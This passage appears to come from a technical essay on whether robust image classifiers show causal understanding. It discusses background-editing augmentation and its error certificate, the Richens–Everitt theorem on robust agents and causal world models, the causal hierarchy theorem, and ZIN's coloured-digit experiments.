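The main weakness was that many edits changed too little. Where Alavi could check, the generator damaged the object in at most 0.3% of the edited training images, but only 14% to 43% of accepted edits changed the type of background. The generator also couldn't reliably add or remove watermarks. An edit that leaves the background unchanged can pass a check for damage to the object, but it doesn't help train the classifier not to rely on the background.

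The low rate of damage is due more to the editing method than to the validator. In a pilot study, a generator that could redraw the whole picture altered the object in 75% to 81% of its edits. Among the edits that the validator accepted, the share was still 39% to 81%. Restricting the generator to the area outside the object brought the share to zero. Alavi measured changes in pixels, so some of the altered birds and cars may still have matched their labels.

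A weak validator performs worse when the search favors the most disruptive edits. Alavi trained a network to find edits that changed the classifier's predictions, with CLIP as the validator, and the network painted over the object. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the animal in the cat and dog images, and 92% of those that altered the bird in the two-shortcut Waterbirds images.

### What the error certificate covers

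Alavi also gives an upper limit on a trained classifier's error on edited images. It works for any classifier, not just linear ones. Leaving aside allowances for limited sample sizes, it is

error on edited images ≤ error on ordinary images + max over kinds of edit of [*Γ* / (1 − *δ̄*)],

where *Γ* is the share of accepted edits that change the prediction and *δ̄* is an upper bound on the share of accepted edits that are bad.

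Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of ordinary images, 3% of accepted background edits change its answer, and up to 10% of those edits could be invalid. In the worst case, 10% are invalid and all the changed answers come from the valid 90%. The classifier then changes its answer on 3/90 = 3.3% of valid edits, so its error on them is at most 2% + 3.3% = 5.3%.

The limit held in all 200 simulated trials and in every test on images, though it was often loose. On the two-shortcut Waterbirds, it was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%. It requires images not used for training or for choosing the edits, and a fresh, error-free check of the accepted edits.

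It also assumes that the validator doesn't favour images or edits on which the classifier does well. The true error exceeded the limit in 98% of trials when a simulated validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed the prediction, and in none when it rejected 50% of them.

The certificate applies only to images with one edit. In one simulation, reversing either of two shortcuts alone changed about a fifth to a quarter of the predictions, but reversing both made the classifier wrong on every image with an intact core. The certificate also does not limit the error on the worst group within the edited images, or the error from shortcuts that no edit changes.

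Images and labels alone don't determine which feature an edit should preserve. Alavi shows that when there is one core feature and one shortcut, two causal models can fit the same images and labels but disagree about which feature is the shortcut. A classifier that gets 95% of the reversed images right under one model gets 5% right under the other. Someone therefore has to decide what the label refers to before a validator can check any edits.

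## Whether robustness shows causal understanding

A classifier trained on edited images may stop responding to the background because a person decided that the background was irrelevant. Its predictions then stay stable when the background changes, but the person made the causal judgement. Researchers often treat such stability as evidence of causal understanding. In *CURVE*, Liang, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a system that estimates collision risk from a graph of the objects in a driving scene. They assume that the more stable the system's internal representation is across environments, the more closely it matches the true causal factors, though they concede that those factors cannot be perfectly isolated in practice.

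### Insensitivity, intended features and causal knowledge

Someone who sees a cow classifier pass a background test might conclude any of three things:

- The classifier is insensitive to the ground, so its prediction stays the same when the ground changes.
- It relies on the intended features, such as the animal's horns and build.
- It has causal knowledge. It represents how place, animal and ground affect one another, and could use this to answer questions it was not trained on.

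A program that labels every picture "cow" is completely insensitive to the background. A more useful program might find the animal, black out everything else and pass the result to an ordinary network. If the cut-outs are exact, changing the background never changes the network's input, so the program passes every background test with a background gap of zero. But if most camels in the training pictures wear halters, the network may still recognize camels by their halters.

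Suppose the engineers remove the halters and the network learns to use humps and horns. It then relies on the intended features, but it still contains no information about why cows are common in Alpine valleys or what would happen if farmers moved them. The engineers knew that moving a camel onto grass doesn't turn it into a cow, and they used that knowledge to build the program.

A background test gives causal knowledge to the tester, not the classifier. Running the classifier on two versions of a picture with different backgrounds is an experiment on the classifier, and it shows whether the background affects the prediction. It doesn't show whether a place affects which animals live there.

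### A theorem about agents that adapt

Very demanding forms of robustness nevertheless require causal knowledge. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that does well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data.

In their setup, the world consists of variables linked by a causal graph, with a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables and makes a decision. It then receives a utility, which depends on the decision and on the state of the world. Image classification fits this description: the decision is the predicted label, and the utility can be 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. A policy is a rule that turns observations into decisions, and the agent's regret is

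regret = average utility of the best policy − average utility of the agent's policy.

The shifts are "local interventions", which change a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores all other variables. For example, an intervention might set the ground to sand, or turn every cow into a camel and every camel into a cow. The agent must keep its regret at or below some bound *δ* for every such intervention on every variable and every random mixture of them.

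Richens and Everitt make two main assumptions. The first is that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the world that determine the utility. This holds for classifiers, since labelling a picture of an animal doesn't change the animal. The second is that no single policy is best under all distributions.

If *δ* is zero, the agent's policies determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the utility, including variables the agent never observes. This holds for almost all tasks. The exceptions require finely tuned numbers, as when a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average. If *δ* is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to *δ*, and weak causal links may go undetected. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

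The proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent's decisions switch. Suppose an agent bets on whether the next animal will be a cow or a camel, and gets one point for being right. It sees no picture, but receives an exact description of how someone has altered the world. If the place is set to the Alps, it bets on a cow. If every animal is replaced by a camel, it bets on a camel. Now let a weighted coin choose between these two interventions, with probability *q* for the Alps. The chance of a cow is *q* · P(cow | do(Alps)), so the agent should bet on a cow only while this product is above one half. If it switches at *q* = 5/7, then

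P(cow | do(Alps)) = (1/2) / (5/7) = 0.7.

The same procedure for the desert might give 0.1. Since the two probabilities differ, the place affects the animal. One can then work backwards through the graph in the same way, finding the causes of the place, then their causes. This requires knowing the utility function and the list of variables, but not how the variables are connected. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) works through an abstract example with the same numbers.

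Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

Later work extends the result, mostly to agents that act on their surroundings. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) drops the assumption that decisions leave the relevant parts of the world unchanged, so its version covers a factory robot that moves and transforms products.

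Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that pursue sequences of sub-goals. Let *P* be the probability that a given action in one state leads to a certain other state. If an agent handles every goal of up to *n* sub-goals with a failure rate of at most *δ* relative to the best possible agent, its policy determines *P* with an error of at most

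√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))).

With *P* = 0.5, *n* = 101 and *δ* = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. So even an agent that succeeds only half as often as the best one must encode fairly accurate predictions if it can handle long sequences.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst-case bound with a bound on average regret and allows agents to choose at random. The proof turns prediction into a choice between bets. If one option succeeds 75% of the time and the other 25%, each percentage point of probability that the agent puts on the worse option adds two thirds of a percentage point to its relative regret. An agent with 2% regret on such bets therefore picks the worse option 3% of the time, and its choices show which outcome is more likely.

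### Does the theorem cover an image classifier?

The agent in the theorem receives a description of each shift, whereas a fixed classifier receives only a picture. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem would still apply to an agent that could keep its regret low without the description, because an agent that receives the description can ignore it.

But a fixed classifier can't be optimal under all the shifts, because it is a single policy and the theorem assumes that no single policy is always best. The recovery method also can't be applied, because it relies on changes in the answer to a given picture, and a fixed classifier's answer never changes.

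The approximate version doesn't help, because the shifts it requires are too severe. One of them puts a camel in front of the camera while forcing the image to be a clear picture of a cow. An agent that knew about this shift would answer "camel". A fixed classifier that recognizes cows would answer "cow" and be wrong every time, so its regret would be 1, the highest possible.

Robustness tests require much less. They change the background and leave the animal visible, so the right answer stays the same. As a step toward their theorem, Richens and Everitt show that one policy is best under every distribution if the agent observes everything that affects the utility apart from its own decision. Ceriscioli and Mohan state that an agent can therefore be robust without learning a causal model where shifts never change the best policy. A classifier given only clear photographs with new backgrounds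 is in much the same position.

When pictures are ambiguous, however, an agent's answers can reveal part of the causal model. Suppose a brown shape in fog appears in 6% of cow pictures and 3% of camel pictures. If the two animals are equally common, the shape is a cow with probability 2/3. If only a fifth of the animals are cows, it is a camel with probability 2/3. An agent that is told the mix and adapts to it should switch its answer when cows make up a third of the animals. Switching at that point reveals that cows produce this shape twice as often as camels do. A fixed classifier gives the same answer for every mix, so its answer doesn't reveal this ratio.

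The extension to sub-goals still doesn't cover fixed classifiers. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent reveals nothing useful about the transition probabilities if all its goals concern the immediate result of its first action. Their proof is for agents that act on their surroundings, but a classifier gives only one answer, so it has even less need to predict what happens next. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test.

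A model that accepts both written instructions and an image is closer to the theorem's agent, because a user can describe the shift to it. The theorem would apply if the model adapted well enough to enough shifts, and one would have to measure whether it does.

Even for agents that meet the conditions, what the theorem establishes is disputed. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that having a world model depends on how a mind works internally, while the proof concerns only behaviour. By analogy, an economist can work out a utility function from a consistent gambler's bets, but the gambler need not have computed one. The objection seems right. Richens and Everitt describe the policy as "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that someone with full access to the policy could extract the model, but this doesn't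 establish whether the agent uses anything like it.

### What labelled pictures leave open

The main argument against reading causal knowledge into a classifier starts from its training data. Many SCMs over the same observed variables imply all the same associations as the true SCM of a process. If they all also implied the same results for every intervention, the level of intervention would "collapse" into the level of association, and observation alone would answer every question about interventions. The causal hierarchy theorem, proved by Bareinboim and colleagues, states that the levels almost never collapse, meaning that a collapse has probability zero for an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution. A collapse of intervention into association is impossible for any SCM.

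In one of their examples, half of the patients take a drug, half recover, and recovery is statistically independent of taking the drug. The drug may do nothing. But the same data would arise if every untreated patient who did not recover would have recovered with the drug, while the drug made no difference to anyone else. In that case, giving the drug to everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

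Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised learning, which includes ordinary image classification, at the level of association. Labelled pictures from a single source therefore can't establish what would happen after an intervention, however many there are. A network trained on them could still have the right causal relations, either by luck or because its design favours them.

Bareinboim and colleagues stress that the theorem is not a general impossibility result, since the assumptions encoded in a causal graph often make it possible to answer questions about interventions from observations. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) describes such assumptions as narrowing the set of causal models considered. Some are justified by expert knowledge, and others by the argument that the excluded models are a negligible part of all possible models. Training data can also provide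 more than associations, for example when they include edited pictures.

This is compatible with Richens and Everitt's result. An agent's best decisions under all the shifts they consider are enough to answer every question about interventions. Labelled images from one source can't answer all of those questions, so they can't determine the decisions either. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new domains involves a hidden problem of causal discovery.

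Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show how the difficulty arises with coloured digits. They describe two processes, each with two equally common environments:

- Shape is stable, as in Coloured MNIST. It agrees with the label 75% of the time, and colour 80% or 90%, depending on the environment.
- Colour is stable. It agrees with the label 85% of the time in both environments, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

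The two processes produce identical data when the environments are pooled. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of cases, only shape in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25% and neither in 3.75%. The pooled data therefore cannot show which feature will remain reliable. Alavi's two causal models, which disagreed about which feature was the shortcut, illustrate the same problem. Lin and colleagues prove that for any data generated in this way, another process with different stable features would have produced the same distribution.

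Lin and colleagues used the second process to make a dataset called MCOLOR, and trained several methods on it and on Coloured MNIST. In each test set, the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL uses an ordinary network to guess the environments, then looks for invariant features. LfF (learning from failures) gives more weight to pictures that a simpler network gets wrong.

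| Method | Test accuracy when shape is stable | Test accuracy when colour is stable |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the stable feature only | 72.1% | 85.0% |
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with the true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL relied on shape both on Coloured MNIST, where shape is the stable feature, and on MCOLOR, where it is the shortcut. Its success on Coloured MNIST therefore doesn't show that it can identify which feature matters. EIIL works when ordinary training (ERM) relies heavily on the shortcut, but on MCOLOR ERM relied mainly on the stable feature. ERM relies on colour in both datasets because colour is the better predictor in the pooled data, so it looks robust on MCOLOR even though it hasn't distinguished causes from shortcuts.

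IRM did well on both datasets because it received the true environments, which differ between the two processes. Lin and colleagues also propose a method that infers environments from other recorded information, such as the time or location of each picture, and they derive the conditions this information must meet.

Even a method that picks the right feature both times produces a classifier that relies only on that feature. The IRM network trained on MCOLOR maps colours to labels. It doesn't represent that the label influences the digit's shape, so it couldn't predict what would happen to the shapes if someone changed the labels.

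### When invariance is enough

One reply is that engineers rarely need causal knowledge inside the classifier. A hospital that wants its pneumonia detector to work on a new scanner needs accurate predictions that don't change with the scanner, whether or not the network represents how scanners work. It can test for those directly, though only as well as independence tests and generated scans allow.

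Causal knowledge becomes necessary when the best answer changes with the shift, but a person can sometimes supply it. Suppose a network gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia in a hospital where 40% of the scans show the disease. In a hospital where only 10% do, the same scan should give

odds = (0.6/0.4) × (0.1/0.9) / (0.4/0.6) = 0.25,

or a probability of 20%. This correction assumes that the disease affects the scan and that only the frequency of the disease has changed. The network doesn't have to represent either assumption, provided the person making the correction has good reason to believe them.

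Those who see robustness as a sign of causal knowledge can reply that such knowledge comes in degrees. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts will still reveal part of the causal model. This is plausible for shifts that change the best decision. But a test that includes only background changes that leave the right answer the same may reveal none of the model.

Invariance can also be the wrong goal, as the eyeshine example showed. If fog completely hides an animal but leaves the sand visible, the sand is useful evidence of which animal it is, unless a researcher assigned the animals to grass and sand at random.

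### Testing for causal knowledge

The fog example suggests a test for models that accept a written description along with a picture. The tester shows the same foggy picture twice, first with a description saying that the photographer found the animal there, then with one saying that a researcher assigned animals to grass or sand at random. With the cows and camels of the earlier examples, the probability that an animal on sand is a cow should be 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. Neither the program that blacks out the background nor a classifier that always follows the ground can give both answers. A model's training text might include similar examples, so the tester should use invented species and teach the model their usual habitats through pictures.

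A more precise version would vary the announced share of cows and record the share at which the model's answer to an ambiguous picture changes. Richens and Everitt applied their recovery method to simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, to see how the accuracy of the recovered causal model depends on the agent's regret. Richens and colleagues report that their own method can recover accurate models even from agents that fall well short of the theorem's requirements.

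Another approach is to intervene on the network's internal workings. Richens and Everitt cite *Emergent World Representations* (2022), in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered it, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions unlike any in training. This is better evidence about the network's workings than accuracy alone, because it shows that the network uses the representation. But representing the current board is different from modelling how actions change it, a distinction Richens and colleagues also make. A similar experiment on an image model could alter its representation of the place and check whether its predictions about both the animal and the ground change accordingly.

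The tester could also give the system a new task without retraining it. A causal model can be used for any goal that depends on the same variables, so a system that has one and can use it should be able to predict, for example, which camera sites would photograph fewer cows if farmers moved their herds from the valleys to the coast. A cow classifier can't be asked this question because it takes only images as input.

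Passing all these tests would show knowledge of interventions, but not of counterfactuals. Nayebi proves that even exact knowledge of what each action leads to doesn't, in general, determine what would have happened in a particular case under a different action. Similarly, when a generator redraws a patient's X-ray for another scanner, ordinary scans don't generally determine what that scanner would have shown for that patient. Testing for counterfactual knowledge would require cases in which the tester knows the mechanisms and the noise terms, such as scenes rendered by a graphics program.
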